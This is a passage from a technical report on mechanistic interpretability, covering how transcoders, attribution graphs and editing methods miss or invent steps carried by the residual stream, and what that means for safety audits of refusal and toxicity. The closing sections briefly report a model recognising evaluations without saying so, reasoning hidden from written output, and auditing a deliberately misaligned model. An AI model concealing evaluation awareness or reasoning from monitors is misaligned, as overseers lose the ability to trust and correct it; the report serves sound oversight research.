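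A simple success rate will also hide differences between layers if almost any layer can produce the requested answer. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing which layers of Gemma 3 to edit. Edits to the last three layers succeeded 94.8% of the time, against 95.2% for layers chosen by causal tracing and 96.0% for layers chosen separately for each input. Scores for how well the edits generalised differed more, at 70.9, 75.0 and 76.3 respectively.

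*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared causal tracing scores with the success of edits in two models that fill in masked words. Across layers, the correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream continued to work well in later layers where the tracing scores had fallen. Causal tracing, gradients and disabling MLP blocks all pointed to similar locations for facts, so faulty tracing is unlikely to explain these results.

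Dream's results are consistent with the stream keeping the subject available to later blocks. But the stream also runs past LLaDA's blocks, and the best layers to edit in LLaDA closely matched the traced ones. Carried information can therefore explain why an edit works outside the traced layers, but not how well it works in each layer. That may also depend on how clearly the block's neurons identify the subject and how strongly later layers respond to what the block writes. Makelov's explanation would be much stronger if these two quantities predicted the best layer to edit in both models.

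Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B because disabling the MLP blocks there made the largest difference compared with disabling attention. It also tests eight candidate ranges by editing 1,000 facts in each. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) instead chooses layers using the gradients for the old and new answers, citing repeated findings that tracing scores predict editing success poorly. Nearly all of this evidence concerns simple facts about a named subject, and *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) cautions that other kinds of learning may not follow the same pattern.

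## Feature graphs: repeated features and skipped steps

Subspace patching tests one direction at a time, while sparse dictionaries learn thousands or millions of directions, called features, at once. Researchers use these features as the nodes of graphs that trace how a model reaches its answer. How such a graph shows information that passes through unchanged depends on whether the dictionary describes the whole residual stream or only what the MLP blocks add to it.

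### One vector, eight nodes

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector x from a few features:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here z is a long list of feature activations, TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, b is a learned offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction.

Suppose the MLP block in layer 3 writes a vector for "Copenhagen" to the residual stream, where it stays unchanged until the MLP block in layer 11 reads it. If researchers train a separate autoencoder on the stream after every layer, the autoencoders after layers 3 to 10 all have to reconstruct this vector, so each will probably have a Copenhagen feature. The graph then has eight nodes for a single write, so it shows the vector passing through the layers but makes this look like seven further steps.

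Such repetition is common. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky et al., 2024) matched features between layers. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) cites it for the finding that autoencoders on neighbouring layers of the stream learn very similar features. But autoencoders on the outputs of neighbouring MLP blocks learn different ones. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes how to find a feature's successor by multiplying its direction by the next layer's encoder weights and seeing which features respond.

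Matched features also tend to keep their meaning. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares automatically written descriptions of features in neighbouring layers. Their average similarity was 0.682 when the features matched very strongly and 0.157 when they matched weakly. Most of the strong matches were features for a single name, such as "Cruz" or "Scott". These are an easy case for pass-through because the token's embedding already identifies the name.

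*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* tests causal links between features by setting one feature at a time to zero and recording how the next layer's features change. On the text "Copyright (C", the largest effects formed chains of features with similar meanings, including one chain for text inside parentheses. Removing that whole chain on a different prompt lowered the probability of a closing parenthesis from 42.2% to almost zero, while removing an arbitrary chain of the same size lowered it by 3 percentage points.

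The model evidently uses this information, but the links in the chain don't show that any block did anything with it. If the skip connection alone carries a feature forward, removing the feature at one layer also removes it at the next. The chain also wasn't sufficient by itself, since removing all the features outside it ruined the output.

### What a transcoder models

A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input:

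ŷ = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b₁) + b₂

The function σ sets weak activations to zero. Because the skip connection adds x separately, the transcoder doesn't have to reconstruct information that the MLP leaves unchanged. In the Copenhagen example, a transcoder graph would have one node for the write in the third layer and a direct edge from it to whatever reads it in the eleventh. A chain of eight Copenhagen features would mean that eight MLP blocks had each written something, such as another copy of the same vector.

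*DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders to two branches of an image generator. One branch mostly carries the text prompt's features through, while the other combines them with the image. The transcoders' normalised error was 0.001–0.011 on the text branch and 0.04–0.30 on the image branch. *DifFRACT* attributes the lower error on the text branch to its MLP blocks making less drastic changes.

### Many routes in one edge

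Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, use transcoder features to build attribution graphs. Each graph explains a model's output on a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the output logits, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct. To make the effect of one feature on the next linear, they hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is then

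edge = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of s, and w is the sum over all linear routes from s to t. These routes can use skip connections, attention heads with fixed weights, or both.

Suppose both features are at the same position and a_s is 2. The direct path contributes 0.4 to w, a head that attends to its own position contributes 0.3, and a route through two heads contributes −0.1. So w is 0.6, and the edge is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The edge would also be 1.2 if the direct path contributed 0 and a head contributed 0.6. The graph includes pass-through in either case, but a reader can't tell how much of the edge it accounts for.

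Ameisen and colleagues calculate the skip-connection part separately when they study connections that hold across prompts. This part is a virtual weight, so it doesn't depend on the prompt. Many of the largest virtual weights are interference between features that never occur together. Weighting each connection by how often and how strongly its features are active together makes the ranking much easier to interpret, but it can also rank connections with tiny original weights highly.

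Fixing the attention weights hides another kind of step, the computation of where each head attends. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show why the heads attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features around the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right.

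### Seven steps collapsed into the first layer

Most of the graphs in *Circuit Tracing* use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = sum over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′)

where a(ℓ′) holds the activations of the features that read layer ℓ′. If several MLP blocks write the same concept, one feature can stand for all of them. Some researchers still use a separate transcoder for each layer, as in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

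Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model, with 10 million features each. The average path from the input tokens to the output had 3.7 steps with the per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph represented all of these features with features in layer 1, the model's first layer with an MLP block.

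The shorter cross-layer graph is easier to read, and a single missing feature is less likely to break a path through it. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that it can hide a real interaction. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. If the model works this way, they write, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to the model's mechanism.

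The published diagrams are even smaller. Automatic pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by only 20%. Ameisen and colleagues then select the parts they find most noteworthy, often leaving out "boring" but necessary ones, such as the features that detect that an addition prompt is a maths problem. They chose not to measure how much of the answer the remaining diagram explains.

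They suggest that a more principled method might exclude features that are active on every prompt in a family. This would make the selection less subjective but would also remove whatever the prompts share, as a contrast prompt does.

### A second step that disappears

Nobody knows for certain which Copenhagen graph is right, because nobody knows exactly how the model works. Lange and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* by setting the weights of a small network by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false.

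The network consists of two MLP blocks with skip connections. The first block computes four values:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If a is true and b is false, then e is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In the opposite case f is 1, and if a and b agree, both are zero. The second block combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

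| a, b, c, d | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the stream. The skip connection carries a, b, c and d past the first block, but the second block reads only e, f, g and h.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the outputs of both blocks perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer formed a lookup table, and four of them each recognised one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true. A feature of this kind could be

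p = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

which is 1 for the input in the table's first row and 0 for the other fifteen. It can write e and g into the first block's output and i into the second's. The resulting graph goes from the inputs to p and from p straight to the answer. The values e and g appear to lead nowhere.

Removing e from the stream between the two blocks shows that this graph is wrong. In the real network, the sum e + f + g + h falls from 2 to 1, so i falls from 1 to 0. The graph predicts that i stays at 1, because p writes it directly. Lange and colleagues confirmed that breaking the link between the blocks breaks the network. A set of per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but its second-layer features read only the four intermediate values, as the real second block does.

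The cross-layer graph thus makes the opposite error to overlooking pass-through, because it leaves out a real intermediate step.

### Why training favours the shortcut

Training rewards a transcoder for accurate reconstruction and for having few active features, but not for copying the model's steps. In the XOR network, some first-layer features have to be active anyway to reconstruct e, f, g and h. If they also write i, the transcoder doesn't need to activate another feature in the second layer.

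The extra writing is cheap. The penalty in *Circuit Tracing* is proportional to

tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a)

for each feature, where a is its activation, c is a constant, and ‖W‖ is the length of all its output vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length √9 = 3. With c × a equal to 1, the penalty is tanh(3), or about 1. Nine separate features that each write to one layer would cost 9 × tanh(1), or about 6.9. In a transcoder that simply limits the number of active features, additional outputs cost nothing.

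This saving is reasonable if nine blocks really write the same thing. But the penalty is equally low if the ninth block computes something new from what the eighth wrote, as long as an early feature can predict the result.

Lange and colleagues propose adding up the lengths of a feature's output vectors, so that nine vectors of length 1 would count as 9 instead of 3. They had not tested this, but a reader who tried a similar change on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers. This would prevent long shortcuts but not short ones, and training would take less compute.

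### GPT-2, Gemma 2 and the objections

If this explanation is right, cross-layer transcoders should also rely heavily on early features in real language models. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active in each. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, the number of active features was similar across layers.

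For Gemma 2 2B, the analysis used existing transcoders and added up the positive edges in graphs for several dozen prompts. Nearly all the contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers in the cross-layer graphs, while in the per-layer graphs it was spread fairly evenly across layers. This comparison is less controlled because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders.

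The researchers also looked at how Gemma predicts "sell" in the MIT software licence, after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph included late features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and suggested that the model had simply memorised the text, whereas the per-layer graph suggested general grammar plus some memorisation.

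One reader objected that the licence example might show only that this transcoder had missed a feature. Lange and colleagues replied that the training penalty encourages such omissions and that they were working on more examples. They also acknowledge that the cross-layer graph might be accurate for Gemma, and that the extra structure might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

Another reader asked whether the missing step matters if a one-layer transcoder can compute the whole XOR expression. The reply was that a circuit should show how the model gets its answer, and the model uses two steps. A third reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested giving the small network values other than 1 and −1. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original network returns 1, while a lookup table built from features like p returns 0.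 So such a shortcut can fail outside its training data, although this calculation doesn't use the transcoder that Lange and colleagues trained.

Newer results support a milder form of their prediction. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base with 360 active features per token, which it could distribute freely over 36 layers. Most of layers 10 to 22, which are the hardest to reconstruct, received 12 to 14 features each, so the features didn't all collect in the first layers.

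But layer 3 received 13.8 features despite being easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues give the same explanation as Lange, that early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty. This shows that early features help reconstruct later layers, but not whether they skip real intermediate steps.

### Per-layer transcoders can invent shortcuts too

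Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, found a similar problem within a single layer. His network returns the absolute value of each input, using two neurons per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder normally learned the same two features. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that responded to this whole input and produced all three outputs, because training penalises one active feature less than three. The transcoder still reconstructed the outputs well, but its mechanism was wrong. In the real network, a small change to the first input affects only the first output, while in the transcoder the new feature makes that change affect all three.

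Olah proposes penalising a transcoder when its outputs respond to small changes in the input differently from the original block's. This is called Jacobian matching, after the matrix that lists those responses. It removed the memorised feature, although some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where features share neurons.

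*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared these responses in real language models. Many transcoder features corresponded closely to a single neuron in the original MLP block. Across 13 public transcoders, such features made up roughly half of those active in late layers. They accounted for most of the agreement with the original block's responses and were the ones that consistently reappeared when training was repeated from another random start. Other features often represented recognisable concepts but matched the block's computation less well. An extra node in a per-layer graph therefore doesn't prove that the model performs an extra step.

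### An affine map with no features

Part of what an MLP block does is close to linear, and a few sparse features describe this part poorly. Paulo and colleagues therefore added a second route, producing what they call a skip transcoder:

ŷ = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

The term W_skip x + b₂ is an affine map, which multiplies x by a matrix and adds a constant. It can pass x on, rotate it, or cancel part of it, all without activating any feature.

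The measure in this comparison is how much a model's prediction loss rises when a sparse substitute replaces the output of an MLP block. The sparse autoencoders take the block's output as input and reconstruct it.

| Model | Active features | Autoencoder | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
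| Pythia 410M | 32 | 0.49% | | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | | 0.53% |

The features were also slightly easier to interpret than those of plain transcoders. When a language model had to recognise where a feature was active from the feature's description, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 80.9% with 32 active features and from 77.5% to 81.1% with 64. These comparisons with plain transcoders come only from Pythia 160M.

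The improvement in interpretability applies to the named features, and Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of W_skip for future work. If a graph includes W_skip in the linear routes between features, its edges will include some of the MLP block's own computation. Information that the block has transformed can then look as if it had bypassed the block.

They also suggest adding the identity matrix to W_skip, so that the transcoder predicts the whole stream after the MLP block. The unnamed part then becomes (I + W_skip)x, where Ix is pass-through and W_skip x belongs to the MLP block. If W_skip multiplies some direction by −1, for example, the two terms cancel and the block has erased that direction. Someone who studies only the combined matrix will see a zero there and can't tell that the skip connection had delivered the information.

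Lower reconstruction error doesn't always make the model's predictions more accurate. Shabalin and Piotrowski approximated MLP blocks using only their most active neurons and a trained linear correction. When they added a learned skip connection, the reconstruction improved, but the predictions didn't match the original model's any better. The improvement in prediction loss that Paulo and colleagues measured is therefore better evidence for their design than lower reconstruction error would be.

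Google DeepMind (2025) released skip transcoders for its Gemma 3 models as part of Gemma Scope 2, saying that skip and cross-layer transcoders make multi-step computations easier to decipher. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* justifies their affine map on the grounds that MLP blocks behave partly linearly. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release includes transcoders with and without the map for every layer, so researchers can check whether a path in a graph depends on the map.

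### Error nodes

An error node holds the difference, at one layer and position, between what an MLP block wrote and what the transcoder reconstructed. Adding these differences back makes the replacement model's output match the original model's exactly on the prompt under study, but it doesn't guarantee that a change would affect both models in the same way.

Error nodes have edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones. If a block transforms information that reached it through the skip connection, and no feature captures the result, the graph shows no source for the result. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote a request for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

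They use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on important nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the input tokens along paths that avoid error nodes. They report completeness of 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for the per-layer ones, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37, respectively.

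Much of the second difference may reflect shorter paths. If 80% of the input at every step is free of error, a two-step path retains 64% and a four-step path 41%. With the average path lengths as exponents, 0.80^2.3 is about 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 is about 0.40, close to the reported scores. Collapsing several steps into one can therefore raise the replacement score whether or not the model performs those steps. The XOR transcoder would get a perfect score on both measures because it makes no reconstruction errors.

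Error nodes in a graph of residual-stream autoencoders cover more, because each autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole stream. If no feature captures some of the information the stream carries, that information can be part of the error at every layer it passes through.

Experiments on Gemma 2 2B suggest these errors contain useful information. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The experimenters replaced the stream's error nodes in all but the final two layers with their averages at the last word. This left 13% of the model's preference for the right verb form, relative to a baseline with every node at its average. Restoring 25 important features in each of layers 18 and 19 raised this to roughly 75–85%. The model apparently needs information in the earlier errors to compute those features.

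In the graph for this task, the error nodes of successive layers were strongly connected. This would happen if the skip connection carried the same uncaptured information from layer to layer. The errors could also contain partial results that several blocks build together, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Using the carried state as the unit

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) builds its graph from features of the residual stream. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on the stream at every layer and connects features in neighbouring layers, without separate nodes for attention heads or MLP blocks. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them as tokens. Because a graph covering hundreds of tokens would be too large to read, the method averages each feature over all patches.

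The importance of an edge from feature u to feature d is

(effect of d on the class score) × (effect of u on d) × (u − u′)

where u′ is the median activation of u over many images. This resembles edge attribution patching, with the median in place of a contrast prompt, so a feature whose activation is close to its median scores close to zero.

Starting from the last layer, the method keeps the most important features in each layer. Averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits' faithfulness to the output was 94.1% for a standard vision transformer, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. Random sets of features scored about 27–30%. A separate test of the internal connections removed the selected features in one layer and measured how much the selected features in later layers fell. They fell by about 54% on average, compared with 31–36% in random circuits.

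In the circuit for an image of a Granny Smith apple, features for green appear in layers 0 to 5, round shapes in layer 6 and round fruit in layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smith apples appears in layer 9 and remains through the last layer. Strongly connected features in neighbouring layers often have similar directions, which the paper cites as evidence that skip connections preserve them. But the graph captures the effects of attention and MLP blocks only indirectly, so it can't show whether later blocks leave the apple feature unchanged, strengthen it, or erase and rewrite it.

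Some uses don't require that distinction. The circuit for freight cars included a feature for graffiti, which often appears on them in the training images. Removing such misleading features from seven classes made the model better at distinguishing images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue. The average score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%.

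## What this means for safety conclusions

A missing step does the most harm when people use a graph to judge whether a model is safe. Safety conclusions from interpretability often take one of three forms:

- "We found the components responsible for this behaviour, so editing them will remove it."
- "We found no responsible component, so the model doesn't have this behaviour."
- "The graph shows no intermediate step, so the model didn't take one."

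All three treat a finding about named components as a finding about the whole model, including whatever the residual stream carries past those components.

A standard approach relies on the inference about editing. Researchers first locate the parts of a model that cause a behaviour, then change those parts. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises a survey of more than 200 papers around this approach. It lists the residual stream among the things researchers can work on, so the approach doesn't require them to ignore pass-through. But the fact-editing experiments showed that an edit can succeed in a block that never stored the fact. Studies of toxic text show the reverse problem, where turning down neurons that promote a behaviour hardly reduces it.

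### Toxic neurons that survive training

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines how direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes GPT-2 medium less toxic. DPO trains a model on pairs of continuations for the same prompt, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other while discouraging the model from moving far from its original behaviour. The training set had 24,576 pairs, each with one toxic and one harmless continuation.

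To find where the original model represents toxicity, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a vector's entries. It read the final residual stream and correctly classified 94% of comments held back from its training. The probe's weights define a direction in the stream, and Lee and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that write in nearly the same direction. A neuron with input weights k and output vector v adds this to the stream x:

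σ(k · x) v

They selected 128 neurons in this way. Many of these neurons' output vectors raise the logits of insults and swear words. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final stream lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305. DPO lowered it to 0.208.

DPO barely changed these output vectors. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the stream feeding into the toxic neurons had shifted in a consistent direction across prompts, and the neurons responded much less than before.

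Suppose k · x is 3 before training, so the neuron's activation is about 3. If the stream shifts so that k · x falls to −0.5, GPT-2's activation function returns about −0.15. The neuron is then almost inactive, although k and v have not changed.

The shift came partly from earlier MLP blocks, whose output vectors had mostly moved in the opposite direction to the shift. This contributes to the shift because most of GPT-2's neurons have slightly negative activations when inactive, which reverses the sign of what they add. If an earlier neuron has an activation of −0.1, and training changes its output vector so that k · v rises by 0.02, the neuron lowers k · x by 0.002. About 1,750 such neurons could produce the whole fall of 3.5, and the blocks before the layer that Lee and colleagues examined most closely contain about 78,000 neurons.

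A researcher who compared the model's components one by one before and after training would therefore find almost no difference. The change is visible in the residual stream, where many small contributions add up before they reach the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO spreads small changes across the model because it penalises departures from the original.

### How little the toxic neurons explain

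In this account, training still works mainly through the toxic neurons, by keeping their activations low. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They ran each original model with its 256 most toxic neurons set to their average activations after DPO. If the account were right, this should have reduced toxicity nearly as much as DPO does.

The table gives the drop in average toxicity as a percentage of DPO's drop. It also includes two other interventions, with percentages calculated from the scores that Yang and colleagues report.

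| Model | Quieting 256 toxic neurons | Subtracting the toxic direction from the final stream | Changing all neurons whose output became less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9% | 70% | 121% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1% | 63% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% | 94% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 50% | 117% |

Turning the toxic neurons down as far as DPO does reproduced at most a quarter of DPO's effect, and only about a fortieth in Gemma. So finding the components responsible for a behaviour does not guarantee that editing them will remove it. The experiment did not switch the neurons off completely, which might have achieved more.

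Subtracting the toxic direction did much better, probably because it counteracts everything the stream carries in that direction, whichever component wrote it. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers could choose how much to subtract. The percentages show how much such an edit can reduce toxicity, not how much of the original toxicity lay in that direction.

The last column covers slightly more than half of all MLP neurons. Some write in the toxic direction and became less active, while others write against it and became more active. Yang and colleagues selected these neurons because training had made their output less toxic, so we would expect them to reproduce most of the effect together. The figures can exceed 100% because they exclude the other neurons, whose output became more toxic.

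A separate experiment is better evidence that small, widespread changes are enough to reduce toxicity. Without using information from the trained model, Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in the direction expected to lower toxicity. This worked as well as DPO in Llama and better than DPO in the other three models, although the models' text then overlapped slightly less with real Wikipedia passages.

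Yang and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution along the direction of a probe on the final residual stream. This method has the same weaknesses as direct logit attribution. Toxicity may also involve more than one direction. When they split toxicity into several directions in GPT-2 medium, the same neuron could increase it along one and reduce it along another.

DPO made toxic text rarer, but a developer can't infer that it removed the model's ability to produce such text, because the toxic neurons' weights are nearly unchanged. A developer also can't attribute the improvement mainly to lower activation of those neurons.

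Neither study seems to have been directly replicated on newer models. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) starts from the similar premise that earlier preference methods don't erase a model's internal knowledge of the continuations they discourage. As a remedy, it proposes training the model so that a classifier can't distinguish toxic from harmless continuations by their internal vectors, but it doesn't retest the explanation of DPO.

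### Refusal in heads and in a direction

Researchers have also tried to locate where in a model safety training adds the refusal of harmful requests, and some attribute this behaviour to a few attention heads. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that ablating a small group of heads substantially weakened safety in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b. In *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), removing selected heads lowered a probe's refusal score more than removing random heads did.

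Others look for refusal in the residual stream. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction in the stream mediates refusal. This is compatible with the view that refusal depends on a few attention heads, since those heads could write most of what the stream carries in that direction. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) combines the two views by using the refusal direction to rank heads, and finds that safety depends heavily on a small number of them.

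The views lead to different predictions about editing a model to refuse more reliably. If a few heads are responsible for refusal, strengthening them should be enough, and edits that leave them alone should have little effect on refusal. If refusal depends on the total that the residual stream carries along the refusal direction, a change to any component that writes in that direction can raise or lower refusal. Changing a few heads would then affect refusal only to the extent that other components don't offset the change.

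The evidence on heads is mixed. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that zeroing up to 20 heads identified as critical to safety reversed at most one refusal in each of three models. Before the zeroing, each model refused between 39 and 50 of 50 harmful requests. This result contradicts the simplest version of the editing inference for those heads, but it doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the studies used different models and chose heads differently. Other heads may also have compensated for the zeroed ones, as in self-repair.

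The way researchers score heads can leave out part of the explanation for a refusal. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes scoring each head by ablating it alone and averaging the resulting fall in the probability of refusal. An increase counts as zero. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small share of the heads in reasoning models have a strong negative correlation with refusal. A list of the highest-scoring heads would omit them, although their output may help determine how much of the refusal signal is left at the end. Two heads that could each produce a refusal alone might also both score close to zero, because ablating one leaves the other in place.

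A direction found in the stream avoids that problem because it covers the combined output of all the heads and MLP blocks. But it doesn't show which of them to change, and editing the whole stream also affects whatever else the model represents along that direction.

### When a search finds nothing

The toxicity studies also suggest how someone could wrongly conclude that a behaviour is absent. Suppose an auditor receives only the model that Lee and colleagues trained, and ablates its neurons one at a time on ordinary prompts. The toxic neurons are mostly inactive on such prompts, so removing them would change little. The auditor might report that the model has no toxic neurons, even though their weights are almost the same as in the original model. Lee and colleagues didn't run this test, so this result is inferred from how ablation works. An auditor who searched the weights, as Lee and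 colleagues did to find the neurons, would be less likely to miss them.

Wang and colleagues' experiments show this kind of failure directly on a harmless task. For the sentences about Mary and John, each of GPT-2 small's later MLP blocks seemed dispensable on its own, but together they were essential.

A contrast prompt can hide a harmful behaviour just as it can hide a name. Suppose a model gives bad advice whenever a certain phrase appears, and the auditor's original and contrast prompts both contain the phrase. Patching would then compare two cases of the bad behaviour and give a score of zero to anything that depends only on the phrase. This too is an inference, since the experiments that found such zeros used harmless tasks.

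Failing to find a behaviour is stronger evidence that it is absent if the same method can find it in a model known to have it. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a similar check on their own tests. For a safety audit, the known behaviour should also be spread about as widely through the model as the suspected one. A method that reliably finds one harmful neuron could still miss a change spread over tens of thousands of neurons, such as the change DPO makes.

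### When a graph shows no step

In the hand-built XOR network, a cross-layer graph omitted a step that the network certainly takes. This is the best evidence that when a graph leaves out a step, the model may still have taken it. The evidence from real language models, such as the Gemma software licence example, is weaker because nobody knows the true circuit. This report has no comparable test for a safety behaviour, so its warning about safety conclusions is again an inference from how the method works.

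The inference is reasonable because safety questions are often about intermediate steps. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request, and an auditor wants to know whether it refused because of the danger or because it recognised a test. A graph might show a direct path from features for the dangerous words to the refusal. It would look the same if an early feature stood in for the output of a later block that recognised the test. The graph could also miss the recognition if it affected only where attention heads attended, which the graph treats as fixed, or if it ended up in an error node.

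The auditor can test the missing step in the original model. If a vector in the residual stream represents the recognition and the model depends on it, changing that vector on the same request should change the answer. Removing the intermediate value e from the XOR network exposed the false shortcut this way. The test requires a candidate vector, which a graph that omits the step can't supply, so the candidate has to come from another source, such as a method that reads the residual stream directly.

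### Reading the carried state

Methods that read the stream can detect information regardless of which component wrote it. A probe at one position can detect a name whether an attention head has just written it or the skip connections have carried it through ten layers. These methods therefore correct the main omission of component lists, but a successful reading doesn't show where the information came from.

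Interpretability methods have become more important in safety work. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to concentrate on explaining networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Monitors that inspect internal activations could catch problems that its written reasoning doesn't reveal.

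Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

The Jacobian lens, one of Anthropic's newer tools, reads concepts from intermediate layers. It averages Jacobians, matrices that list how later values respond to small changes in earlier ones, over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it found the intermediate quantities in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did. Both versions account for later layers more than a plain logit lens does, because they use the model's own responses to small changes. But a response averaged over many texts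 may not match the model's response on a particular prompt.

Other tools turn activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. The first learns to describe a residual stream vector in words, and the second learns to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

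Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions pointed to cases in which Claude had recognised that it was being evaluated but hadn't said so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. They also tested the tool on a model deliberately trained to be misaligned. Automated auditors with the tool were better at investigating what was wrong than those without it. A test like this makes a negative result more meaningful because the researchers know there is something to find.

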